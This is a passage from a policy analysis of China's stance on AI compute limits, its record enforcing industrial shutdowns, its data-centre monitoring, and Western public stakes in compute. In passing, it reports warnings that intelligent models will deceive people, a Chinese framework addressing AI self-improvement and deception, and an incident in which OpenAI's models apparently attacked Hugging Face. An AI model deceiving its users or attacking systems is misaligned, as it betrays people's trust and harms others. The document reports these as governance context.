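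Two of Yi Zeng's colleagues in the institute's leadership have also expressed concern. Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Xue Lan complained on the panel with Sanders that international AI agreements are fragmented. Neither remark supports a particular limit on compute. Zeng's signature is a personal position, and his role at the institute doesn't make it government policy.

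In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories asked the US government to help "pace" the AI industry after OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hajdari judged soon afterwards that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down, but quotes no Chinese official on the appeal. The workers had addressed Washington, so a lack of comment from Beijing is weak evidence of hostility.

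### Growth targets and chip controls

Besides setting computing targets, the Five-Year Plan calls for exploring artificial general intelligence (AGI). Western researchers often use that term for a system that matches people at nearly all mental work, and some expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence. Chinese laboratories tend to mean something more ordinary, according to Graylin, who was told that AGI is AI "smart enough to do human work" and is one long-term goal among several.

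Beijing's aim to explore AGI is therefore compatible with most of its safety language, because a government can want AI that does human work and also want people to stay in charge of it. That aim would conflict with a training threshold low enough to prevent such a system, and perhaps also with a long pause in frontier development.

In his Shanghai speech, Xi combined the warning about control with a complaint about American policy. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is Beijing's usual description of US technology controls. Graylin found that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance of the people he met. Several argued that laboratories short of chips are more likely to test less thoroughly, so Washington would let Chinese laboratories have more compute if it really cared about safety.

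That argument has some merit. Safety testing requires chips, and a company with few of them may prefer to use them to build a better model. But a laboratory with more chips would not necessarily use the extra ones for safety, and Graylin himself reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules. The argument is also convenient for companies that want to buy American hardware.

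Chinese officials could use the same complaint against a negotiated limit. Washington has restricted China's access to compute for years, and it announced the November rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A proposed cap on computing power might look like another round of export controls unless it restricted American companies just as visibly.

### MIRI's reading and the sceptical one

MIRI concludes from its list that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The list supports this fairly well. Its speakers include Xi, the premier and a vice premier, and they made similar appeals under two American presidents. In October 2026, after MIRI's update, Wang Yi said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts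 on AI development, governance* (2026). In public, Beijing has been noticeably more open to global rules than the Trump administration has.

It is much harder to infer from these statements that Beijing would accept a compute limit. A government can favour global rules because it hopes to write them, and rules on testing or military use would not restrict its data centres. MIRI's list quotes Xi on refining measures against loss of control but omits his request for oversight that is "precise and effective". He may have wanted targeted rules, which would be difficult to reconcile with a national ceiling on compute.

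Sceptics argue that Beijing mainly uses "safety" to mean security and control of information, such as keeping politically sensitive material out of a chatbot's answers. Graylin's contacts close to China's regulators told him that this is the working definition. He concludes that proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI are unlikely to make much progress, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI has better prospects. Sceptics also argue that granting the concessions China wants, such as removing companies from American blacklists, would require Washington to give up a good deal and Beijing little.

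Paul Triolo attended the same conference and left with a different impression. He describes Xi's reference to safety as groundbreaking and points to a growing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that evaluate advanced models. The two accounts partly concern different groups. Graylin was describing regulators and companies, while Triolo paid more attention to safety researchers. Even Triolo finds little public evidence that the strongest of these evaluators, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, can demand access to a private company's model before release.

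TC260's framework, which came out two months after the conference, supports Triolo's view a little. It explicitly addresses self-improvement and deception, which is difficult to explain if Chinese authorities are interested only in censorship. But it does not specify what companies must give up, and the sceptics could reasonably ask to see a measure that requires sacrifices before changing their minds. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives, but that some limited agreements would still be worthwhile because they could give each side a way to check on the other.

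### Which explanation fits the record

Rivalry with the United States is the explanation that best fits Beijing's behaviour. The two governments have made progress on measures that don't affect their relative strength, such as an incident channel and human involvement in military decisions, but have announced nothing that would affect the AI race. Chinese state media and commentators say that Washington asked for AI talks because it fears losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Given such statements, either side could suspect that a proposed limit was meant to weaken it.

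Hajdari cites a Stanford University index that put the leading American model only 2.7% ahead of its best Chinese competitor in March 2026, and argues that a country catching up quickly rarely agrees to slow down. Lu thinks the same progress has made Beijing more attentive to safety. Both may be right, in which case China would become more interested in rules for advanced models but remain unwilling to stop building them.

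The claimed right to develop fits Beijing's public language better than any other explanation. Xi speaks of bridging divides and avoiding "new historical injustice", and WAICO gives those ideas an institution. In September Wang defined a fair relationship with the United States as one in which neither side seeks "unilateral absolute advantage". By that standard, an equal training threshold would be easier to defend than a capacity cap that preserved the American lead. It is hard to tell how much Beijing believes in the right to develop and how much it invokes that right to win support from developing countries.

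Doubt about the risk was probably a better explanation a few years ago. Xi has since publicly named loss of control as a risk, and China's main standards body has described how it might happen. Doubt may still explain why regulators focus mostly on content. Leaders who accept that the danger exists may also consider it too remote to justify giving up growth.

The financial stake has the least direct support as an explanation. In these statements, Chinese officials never cite the cost of data centres, local government debt or the value of state shares as a reason to avoid a limit. Officials seldom disclose such motives, so their silence is only weak evidence against the explanation. But a purely financial motive would not easily explain Beijing's complaints about export controls, because the controls drive customers to chipmakers in which the state has invested. The stake could still make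 ministries and state firms less enthusiastic in private about any proposal.

The explanations are difficult to separate because Beijing has apparently not had to answer an American offer of a joint limit. All four are consistent with a government that praises safety and keeps building. A concrete offer would be more revealing, since each motive would probably lead Chinese negotiators to raise a different objection:

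| Main motive | Likely response to an offer of an equal training threshold |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | asks how China could verify American compliance and whether existing American models would stay in use |
| Right to develop | asks for exemptions or help for poorer countries, and an end to export controls |
| Doubt about the risk | sees little benefit and demands large concessions elsewhere |
| Financial stake | asks for compensation, or for exemptions that keep large state-funded clusters busy |

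These responses are guesses, and a real negotiating team would probably raise several of the objections at once. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but tariffs and the trade truce are the main unfinished business, according to AsiaOne. Trump opposes strong regulation of AI, so he is unlikely to make such an offer there.

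## Whether Beijing could enforce a limit on capacity its own governments paid for

If Beijing accepted a compute limit, it would have to make provinces, cities and state firms obey it, often at their own expense. It has previously closed industrial capacity that local governments had backed, most notably in steel and coal from 2016 and in cryptocurrency mining in 2021. But production returned in all three industries once it became profitable again.

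### The steel and coal cuts

By 2015 China could make about 1.1 billion tonnes of steel a year but made only about 800 million. Local governments had attracted mills with cheap land and credit, and state banks had lent to the mills. State firms owned many of the largest mills and most of the big coal mines. In February 2016 the State Council ordered a cut of 100–150 million tonnes in annual steel capacity within five years. For coal, it ordered the closure of about 500 million tonnes of annual capacity within three to five years and the consolidation of about 500 million more under stronger owners.

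The central government set aside 100 billion yuan to resettle workers. The labour minister expected 1.8 million people to lose their jobs, so the fund came to about 56,000 yuan per worker. A fifth of the money was a bonus for places that closed more capacity than their targets required. Owners got no comparable payment for their plant, although a steelmaker could sell its closed capacity as a quota to another company that wanted to build a new mill.

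Paying the workers was politically urgent. In March 2016 miners at Longmay, a coal company owned by Heilongjiang province, marched over unpaid wages after the governor said the company owed them nothing. He withdrew the claim within days.

By the official count, China had closed 150 million tonnes of steel capacity by 2018, reaching its upper target two years early, and more than 800 million tonnes of coal capacity. But Greenpeace East Asia and the consultancy Custeel calculated in 2017 that 73% of the steel capacity closed in 2016 had already been idle. Operating steel capacity rose by 36.5 million tonnes that year because higher prices led other mills to restart. A city could likewise meet a compute quota by giving up unused racks.

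Beijing was stricter with induction-furnace mills, which were small, mostly private plants that melted scrap into poor-quality steel. Their steel was already illegal, and officials closed about 140 million tonnes of capacity by mid-2017. Investigators found that one mill in Jiangsu was still making the illegal steel and that another in Hebei had built new capacity without permission. Beijing disciplined more than 100 officials over the two cases, including a vice governor of each province.

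Steel output nevertheless reached about 1.05 billion tonnes in 2020, roughly 30% more than in 2015. Part of the increase is statistical, because earlier official figures left out most induction-furnace steel. Coal output fell in 2016, but after power shortages in 2021 Beijing told mines to produce more. In 2023 they produced about 4.7 billion tonnes, a quarter more than before the cuts.

A direct ceiling on output had a quicker effect. In 2021 Beijing told steelmakers not to produce more than they had in 2020. Production was about 12% higher than a year earlier in the first half, but full-year output was 3% lower than in 2020. A slump in construction contributed to the fall.

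The economics of the steel campaign were unusually favourable. Closing surplus mills raised prices for the others, and nobody in the leadership feared that China would fall behind a rival by making less steel. Regulators also told banks to lend less to surplus mills, whereas they are now encouraging lending for compute. In September 2026 a State Council meeting called for better computing infrastructure, and the state-owned Bank of China and its partners promised the industry at least 300 billion yuan of finance by 2030, as Xinhua reports. The money is meant to support at least 100 major AI data centres.

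The steel precedent fits the half-empty local centres fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a treaty required Beijing to close clusters its best AI companies were using.

### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

In Bitcoin mining, computers compete to make a correct guess, and the winner earns new coins. Analysts measure the guessing rate in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one EH/s is 10^18 guesses a second. Most miners use specialised chips that cannot train AI models, but like AI data centres they need a building, cooling and a lot of cheap electricity.

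Some local governments welcomed them for that reason. Inner Mongolia sold miners cheap power, and parts of Sichuan encouraged them to use hydropower that the grid could not absorb. The machines were easy to move. In *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, Rauchs (2021) found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the rainy season of 2020, while the share of Xinjiang, where miners relied mainly on coal power, fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

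Inner Mongolia turned against the miners in early 2021 after missing its energy targets. In May a State Council committee called for a national crackdown, and in June Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. The official reasons were financial stability and energy conservation, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. The central government set up no compensation fund like the one for steelworkers. Owners sold their machines, shipped them abroad or hid them.

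The best-documented case of official backing for cryptocurrency mining is in Fuzhou, Jiangxi province. From 2017 the city's Party secretary, Xiao Yi, arranged subsidies and electricity for a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's power, and he had officials falsify statistics to conceal this. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for bribery and abuse of power. The case shows that Beijing will punish a senior local official for supporting computing it opposes, but also that a city hid a very large user of electricity for several years.

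| Period | China's share of world Bitcoin mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021, before the national ban | 46% | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021, just after it | about 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |

The estimate that China's share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero is almost certainly wrong, because nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining capacity in September alone. The Cambridge estimates rely on the locations of miners' internet connections, as reported by a few mining pools, through which miners combine their efforts. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) concludes that many Chinese miners had probably kept working in secret and used foreign internet addresses until they felt safer.

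The ban did stop many machines, at least for a while. Total worldwide activity, which does not depend on reported locations, fell from an average of about 149 EH/s in January 2021 to 57 EH/s on 27 June. The January average is calculated from the centre's American figures (15.74 ÷ 0.1055).

The figure for late 2025 comes from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), which put Chinese mining at about 145 EH/s. That is nearly the world total for January 2021, although newer machines need much less power for the same work. The company combines pool data with machine sales and software use, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), so its estimate is not strictly comparable with Cambridge's. In a news story carried by LexisNexis, miners said that cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some energy-rich provinces had helped the revival. Overbuilding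 data centres may therefore have weakened Beijing's earlier ban on mining.

Cryptocurrency mining was easier to ban than AI would be to limit, because the leadership saw no strategic value in mining. The rule was also simpler, since any working mine broke it. Inspectors in an AI data centre would have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips.

On the other hand, cryptocurrency miners could hide by spreading their machines across many sites, since each machine works independently. Large training runs are much harder to spread out, so Beijing could probably enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP more reliably than it has enforced the mining ban. The MIRI draft's rule that any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored facility would be much harder to enforce, because a cluster just above that size fits in an ordinary office.

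### Local evasion and central inspectors

Xiao Yi's false statistics were an extreme example of a common problem. Beijing sets the targets, but local governments carry out most of the work and supply much of the evidence that they have done it. They also have their own reasons to protect local industry, including the career incentives that lead cities to build data centres.

Under the national clean-air plan of 2013–17, for example, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, switching off monitors and delaying enforcement. Automatic monitors made it harder to alter the figures. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022) found that Chinese cities' reported levels of PM10, a common measure of airborne dust and soot, rose by 35% as soon as monitoring was automated, which suggests that officials had been lowering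 the earlier figures.

Automating air-quality monitoring did not end the cheating. In Xi'an in 2016, officials got into monitoring stations and stuffed cotton into the air samplers, so the equipment, though working correctly, measured filtered air and understated the pollution.

Beijing responded by sending its own inspectors. The first team went to Hebei around the start of 2016, and by the end of 2017 teams had covered all 31 provincial-level regions. The teams, led by senior officials from outside the province being inspected, took complaints from residents and questioned provincial leaders. The first round led to punishments for about 18,000 people.

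Central teams could do something similar for compute, with only 52 very large AI sites to visit, compared with many thousands of polluting factories. But residents who could see and smell the smoke helped the environmental inspectors. Few people outside a data centre would know what its chips were computing, so inspectors would need access to its records and perhaps informants on its staff.

### *A Narrow Path* in Chinese politics

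A 2025 critique of *A Narrow Path* argues that the plan depends on institutions China does not have. The plan would ban the largest training runs and license smaller ones, relying on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" and the power to stop a training run, revoke a licence or dissolve a company. According to the critique, Chinese regulators answer to the Party and also face pressure from companies and local governments. A regulator might begin by overlooking one under-reported training run and end up concealing a dangerous project.

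One of the critique's examples is Ant Group, a financial technology company. Chinese regulators stopped its stock market listing in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, and the critique treats this as proof that they follow political orders. The case also shows how quickly they can stop a very valuable private project when the leadership wants them to. Their lack of independence would therefore matter most if the leadership's own commitment to the treaty weakened.

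The second objection is that a city that regards an AI laboratory as its champion might delay inspections or help adjust the results of safety tests. The critique suggests that a treaty should offer local authorities equipment, training and common procedures. Beijing could accept these as technical help, and they would also let outsiders see more of what local officials were doing.

Companies might also evade the rules without official help. In the critique's example, a laboratory trains several pieces of a model on local and grey-market chips, keeps each below the threshold and combines them after an audit. This may be less dangerous than it sounds, because the combined model might not be as capable as one trained in a single large run. It would be simpler to spread one run over several data centres and report each part as a separate project. The critique suggests that the Party committees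 inside Chinese companies could help catch such evasion, if their members cared about AI safety.

None of these remedies would work if China's leaders themselves decided to break the agreement. The critique calls this the hardest problem, and expects the temptation to grow as China makes more of its own chips and has less to fear from losing foreign supplies. It recommends including both penalties and benefits from the start, such as trade restrictions for a country that leaves and access to advanced chips for one that stays.

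The critique allows that China might be able to comply. Its main counterexample is civil nuclear power, where the IAEA inspects Chinese facilities and works with two Chinese bodies, the Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Neither is independent of the Party, but competent staff, technical checks and foreign inspectors have produced a system with a good reputation.

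That is a fair reply to the claim that only an independent regulator can enforce technical rules, but it is weaker evidence about a treaty that would require China to give something up. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civilian facilities to offer for IAEA inspection, and the agency inspects only a few of them. The arrangement does not limit China's weapons, and inspectors do not look for hidden sites. Central state companies also run almost all of the country's reactors, whereas AI data centres belong to cities, state operators and private firms. A compute treaty would need inspectors with much more access than the IAEA has in China.

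### What MIIT's monitoring records

Inspectors would need a list of data centres to start from, and MIIT has been compiling one. In September 2026 it announced that the China Computing Power Platform was monitoring capacity nationwide. Xinhua admits that officials previously had an unclear picture of the country's computing resources and that their monitoring lagged. The platform had connected ten provincial-level regions by August 2025 and all 31 a year later, according to the Economic Daily's *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (2026). It is meant partly to support policymaking and industry regulation, and partly to make better use of existing capacity.

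Public accounts of the national platform do not list everything it collects, but local documents give a good idea of what officials ask for. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission explained the registration rule in *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). Three months later, the commission sent out forms for a separate national census ordered by the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration. Xiamen's technical specification, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), sets out the daily reports that data centres send to the city's platform.

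| System | What it covers | Who supplies the data |
|---|---|---|
| National platform's register | sites above 100 standard racks, or 250 kW | owners |
| National census, spring 2025 | built, unfinished and planned sites, with investment, number of chips and domestic share | owners, on stamped forms |
| Xiamen's platform | every chip's identity, brand and model, each customer's name and hourly use | data centres, every day |
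| Shanghai's energy inspections | sites above 800 standard racks, or 2 MW | inspectors and owners |

Xiamen's records would be remarkably useful for enforcing a training threshold. The specification's sample customer rents 100 petaflops, or 0.1 EFLOPS, and keeps the chips 85% busy. The most computing it could do in a day is:

0.85 × 10^17 × 86,400 ≈ 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP

At that rate the customer would need at least 136 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an official could rule out a violation before then without seeing any of its data. The specification identifies each customer by its official company number. If cities shared their records, Beijing could add up what one company had rented in several places. That would expose a company that divided a training run among data centres, unless it rented through other firms.

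The energy inspections are another useful check, because a data centre's electricity use is hard to hide from its power company. The Shanghai commission already lists computing facilities for inspection alongside steel and cement works. These inspections concern efficiency, but inspectors could also establish whether a site was using far more power than its declared chips required.

### What the monitoring misses

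The national register's minimum size, as Shanghai applied it, is too high for some proposed agreements. At about 1 kW per H100, a site just under the 250 kW minimum could hold nearly 250 H100s, more than 15 times the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Working at 40% of their rated speed, these chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about four months. The minimum is low enough for an agreement with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because the same site would need more than 30 years to reach it.

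A register of buildings may miss some new equipment. The Economic Daily describes a Chinese supplier's computing units, which are housed in shipping containers, come in various sizes and can be joined into a cluster of about 1,000 accelerators. An owner could move such a unit by lorry between two inspections.

Private capacity is a larger gap. Science and Technology Daily's *Plan to Promote Computing Power Connectivity* (2025) describes MIIT's interconnection plan as being about "public computing power", and Xiamen's reporting format has a fixed label marking each pool of capacity as public. The register and the census reach further, since Shanghai sent the census to cloud companies as well as telecom operators. But a company that trains its own models on its own chips may report only how many chips it has, without the hourly record that would reveal a large training run. A training threshold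 would mainly concern the big AI companies.

Monitoring a data centre also does not give officials control of it. A national test platform that monitors 1,129 facilities can assign work to only 110 EFLOPS, or about 7% of the country's AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). For the other 93%, Beijing would have to cut off the power or order the owners to stop.

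Some of the figures can be misread. Xiamen's overall "utilisation" is the share of capacity that customers have rented, while separate hourly records measure how busy the chips are. The specification also includes each chip's rated speed but does not fix the number format used to measure it. Its sample entries list two Huawei cards at 280 trillion operations a second each. That is the 16-bit speed of one card but the 8-bit speed of the other, so a treaty based on such data could count the second card at double its 16-bit speed.

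### Why foreign governments might not trust it

Most of this information comes from the owners of the data centres, and local governments that own or subsidise the centres may help to collect it. Shanghai makes companies responsible for the accuracy of their census returns and promises to trace errors. It gave them only five days to complete the forms, so honest mistakes seem likely. An owner with smuggled Nvidia chips would have a strong reason to leave them out.

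Foreign governments would worry more that Beijing itself would cheat. MIIT could keep one register for its own use and show inspectors a different one. If the government controlled the software that reports a chip's activity, it could falsify those reports too, much as officials in Xi'an distorted air-quality readings by stuffing cotton into the monitors.

Inspections could make false entries risky. If 25 of 500 registered sites had misreported their chips and inspectors visited 50 sites at random, they would have about a 93% chance of choosing at least one of the 25, though they would still have to recognise the false report. Random visits to registered sites would not find a site missing from the register. For that, foreign governments would need satellite images, electricity records or a count of the chips entering the country and leaving its factories. If the register contained only 700,000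 of the roughly 812,000 chips that Huawei shipped in 2025, inspectors could ask where the rest had gone.

Beijing has its own reasons to keep the register secret. The Shanghai commission forbids companies to leak or sell their census data to anyone. From the census and records like Xiamen's, Washington could learn how many domestic chips China has, which companies use them and which still depend on Nvidia. It could use that information to enforce export controls.

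Beijing could partly solve this by giving inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole register, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. It could then reveal details of only the sites they chose to visit. Inspectors would learn little about the other sites, but they could be sure that nobody had changed an entry after learning which sites they had chosen.

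## How Western governments' co-investment compares

A compute treaty would bind the United States as well as China, and American public money is at stake too. The federal government owns shares in chip companies, and most states waive taxes for data centres. Private companies still pay for most of the American build-out and own nearly all of it. Trivium China puts capital spending by the largest American cloud companies at $760 billion in 2026, about 28 times what the federal government has invested in company shares across all industries since January 2025.

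### Washington's shares in chip companies

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States. These companies can also claim a federal tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% of the cost of a new factory, starting in 2026. Under President Trump, the government has started taking shares in companies in return for grants.

Intel announced in August 2025 that the US government would buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake costing $8.9 billion. The government had already agreed to give Intel this money. CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received made up $5.7 billion, and the other $3.2 billion came from a Pentagon programme for secure chips. In exchange for the shares, the government also dropped its right to reclaim an earlier grant of $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits.

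*The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the shares were worth $42 billion by July 2026. About a third of them remain in escrow until Intel meets milestones in the Pentagon programme. The holding is similar in size to the third phase of China's Big Fund, which has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $51 billion), although market value and registered capital are different measures.

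Washington's shares in Intel give it very little formal control. It has no board seat and no special right to information, and it has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The Chinese state AI fund has very few votes in DeepSeek but is freer to use them.

The US government had considerable influence over Intel before it owned any shares in the company. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents obtained by WIRED. In Intel's notes of a call, a Commerce Department lawyer warns the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and tells it to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. A shareholder is suing Intel's board and the department, alleging extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, such as immediate release of the grants. A judge is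 due to hear the case on 10 December. If the notes are accurate, Washington's leverage resembled Beijing's power over China's AI labs, which also doesn't depend on owning shares.

Roytburg counts 30 federal equity or similar deals worth $26.7 billion, the largest of which is Intel. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, gives nearly the same total. Many of the deals are in minerals or energy and have little to do with AI. The portfolio has grown quickly from the $10 billion, mostly in Intel, that CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* reported earlier. Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* reports that seven more companies in the AI supply chain, including the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, have signed letters of intent.

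Critics object to the whole approach. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, describes the original stake as a costly mistake that has since grown into a risky portfolio. The Intel shares have been very profitable on paper, so Washington now has $42 billion to lose from a compute limit that hurts Intel, compared with $8.9 billion when it took the shares.

### Possible stakes in AI labs

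The US government does not yet own shares in the leading AI labs. Trump said in June 2026 that it might take some (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026), and OpenAI has since discussed giving it a 5% stake. At OpenAI's June valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, almost exactly as much as the government's Intel shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would then have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to restrict OpenAI's models. The deal would probably need an act of Congress.

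OpenAI wants the other labs to contribute, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further with a bill to put 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund, which his office values at $7 trillion. Ma's (2026) *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, dismissed the idea as a "stupidity tax". Sanders also wants to halt data-centre construction. His fund would give the public enough votes to slow the companies down, but it would also pay the public an annual dividend that could shrink if the companies slowed.

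### A quarter of Nvidia's sales to China

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has received POs from Chinese customers*. Çıtak (2026) notes in *Trump greenlights H200 AI chip sales to China with 25% revenue cut* that the rate for less capable chips had been 15%.

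There is little sign that Washington has earned much from the arrangement. Deliveries had not begun by June 2026, and Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing products in China this quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

The sum would be fairly modest even if Beijing changed its mind. If it admitted the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong and they sold for an assumed $25,000 each, the American share would be:

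0.25 × 600,000 × $25,000 = $3.75 billion

The US government would earn money from selling computing power to China, but the Chinese government has turned it down to protect its own chipmakers. A cap on China's total computing capacity would put this income at risk, but it is too small to affect American policy much.

### State tax relief for data centres

American states support data centres mainly by not taxing their equipment. Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, counts 36 states with some kind of tax incentive, and Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, says 38 to 40 states offer sales-tax exemptions.

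The cost of data center tax exemptions can grow quickly. Texas's exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year until 2022, more than $150 million in 2023 and at least $1.3 billion this year (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*). At the state's 6.25% tax rate, this year's figure implies about $21 billion of untaxed purchases. Ohio gave up nearly $1.6 billion in 2025 (Halbert, 2026, *Data center tax breaks cost Ohio schools*).

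Texas and Ohio together forgo about $2.9 billion a year in tax. Reuters' incomplete count of Chinese state investment in computing centres in 2024 came to roughly $3.4 billion. The Chinese state may own the assets it pays for, whereas Texas and Ohio get no ownership in return for the tax they waive.

The short life of AI chips makes the exemptions more valuable to data-centre owners. Hong cites a Tax Foundation estimate that the owner of a $5 billion data centre could easily spend over $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment. In Texas, the exemption would save that owner more than $60 million a year. Still, *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that repeal could raise the cost of new data centres by 7% or more, which suggests that the tax relief covers only a small part of each project's cost.

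Many states have begun to reconsider their tax breaks for data centres. *States consider ending data center tax breaks* (Sowers, 2026) describes a growing backlash. The chair of the Texas senate's finance committee calls the latest cost "unsustainable" and may propose repeal. Washington's governor wants to end his state's last exemption for new data centres. Virginia has compromised by taxing data centres' electricity use while keeping its billion-dollar incentive (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Chinese provinces have been much less willing to cut back, even after Xi Jinping criticised them.

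### One programme each in Britain and the European Union

The British government spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, so its capacity is about 5.4 EFLOPS. China Telecom alone has 13 times as much AI capacity. The university runs the machine, mainly for researchers. Britain would lose research rather than revenue if it closed, because no city borrowed money to build it in the hope of future rent.

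The European Union has a larger plan. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and it later spoke of building up to five. Under its July 2025 proposal, the EU budget would pay up to 17% of a site's capital cost, the participating countries would pay at least as much, and private investors would supply the rest. If the EU and the participating countries each paid 17%, the public share would be 34%, close to the plausible estimate of 40% for China.

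If their chips were as fast as H100s, five such sites would have at least 495 EFLOPS, nearly a quarter of China's official AI capacity in June 2026. A treaty that froze capacity before they opened would leave the EU with a low limit and little benefit from the programme. European negotiators might therefore share China's dislike of a cap that preserves the American lead.

### The five points side by side

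| | China | United States | Britain (Isambard-AI) | EU (gigafactories, as planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of support | shares, bonds, bank loans, subsidies and state firms' own spending | tax relief, chip grants, shares and government contracts | grant | grants alongside private capital |
| Who owns and runs the centres | state operators, city companies and private firms | almost entirely private firms | a university | consortia with private partners |
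| Who bears the first loss | state and private owners | private shareholders | national government | private and public investors |
| Which government pays | central, provincial and city | federal for chips, state and local for data centres | national | EU and member states |
| How owners reach decision-makers | ministries, SASAC and personal ties | lobbying, lawsuits and campaign money | research funding bodies | national governments and the Commission |

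The federal government is also a large customer of the cloud companies. Its main agencies committed about $7 billion to cloud contracts in the 2022 fiscal year, according to *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries by Jernite, Chen and colleagues. These contracts give Washington some influence over the companies without making it responsible for their debts. If Amazon built a data centre that nobody wanted, its shareholders would take the loss, whereas a Chinese city's financing vehicle in the same position might have to ask the city for help.

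In November 2025 the US Energy Department lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. OpenAI also discussed federal loan guarantees with the government in 2025, according to The Statesman's *Why the US government could soon own stock*. A guarantee costs nothing at first, but taxpayers would owe the debt if the borrower failed. Such guarantees would bring the American system closer to China's, where lenders may expect the state to rescue a local company.

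American owners can fight a limit in public by suing the government, hiring lobbyists and paying for election advertising. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Chinese state firms rely on personal ties and on SASAC, so their influence is harder for outsiders to see. An Intel shareholder has sued the Commerce Department, but an investor in SMIC would probably have little success suing the finance ministry.

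Some American decision-makers are also shareholders. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. No one has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his assets are in a trust that his children manage. A limit that lowered Intel's share price would still cost the president money.

### What a government can lose without owning anything

The US government's stake in taxes is probably much larger than its stake in shares. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, of which data centres supplied $107.6 billion. Its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If taxes took 15% of its profit, the bill for the quarter would be:

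65.3 ÷ 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ $11.5 billion

Nvidia may owe more tax for a single quarter than the $8.9 billion Washington exchanged for its Intel shares, although some of that tax would go to other governments. The US government owns no part of Nvidia, but a halt to data-centre construction would sharply reduce the tax it collects from the company.

Local governments can depend on data centres too. A 2024 review by the Virginia legislature's audit commission found that data centres provided as much as 31% of local revenue in one of the state's established data-centre areas. Most of this revenue comes from property taxes, which the state's sales-tax exemption doesn't affect. A county in that position would resist a treaty that closed its data centres. A state that exempts data centres from sales tax has less reason to object to a halt in new purchases, because it collects no sales tax on them.

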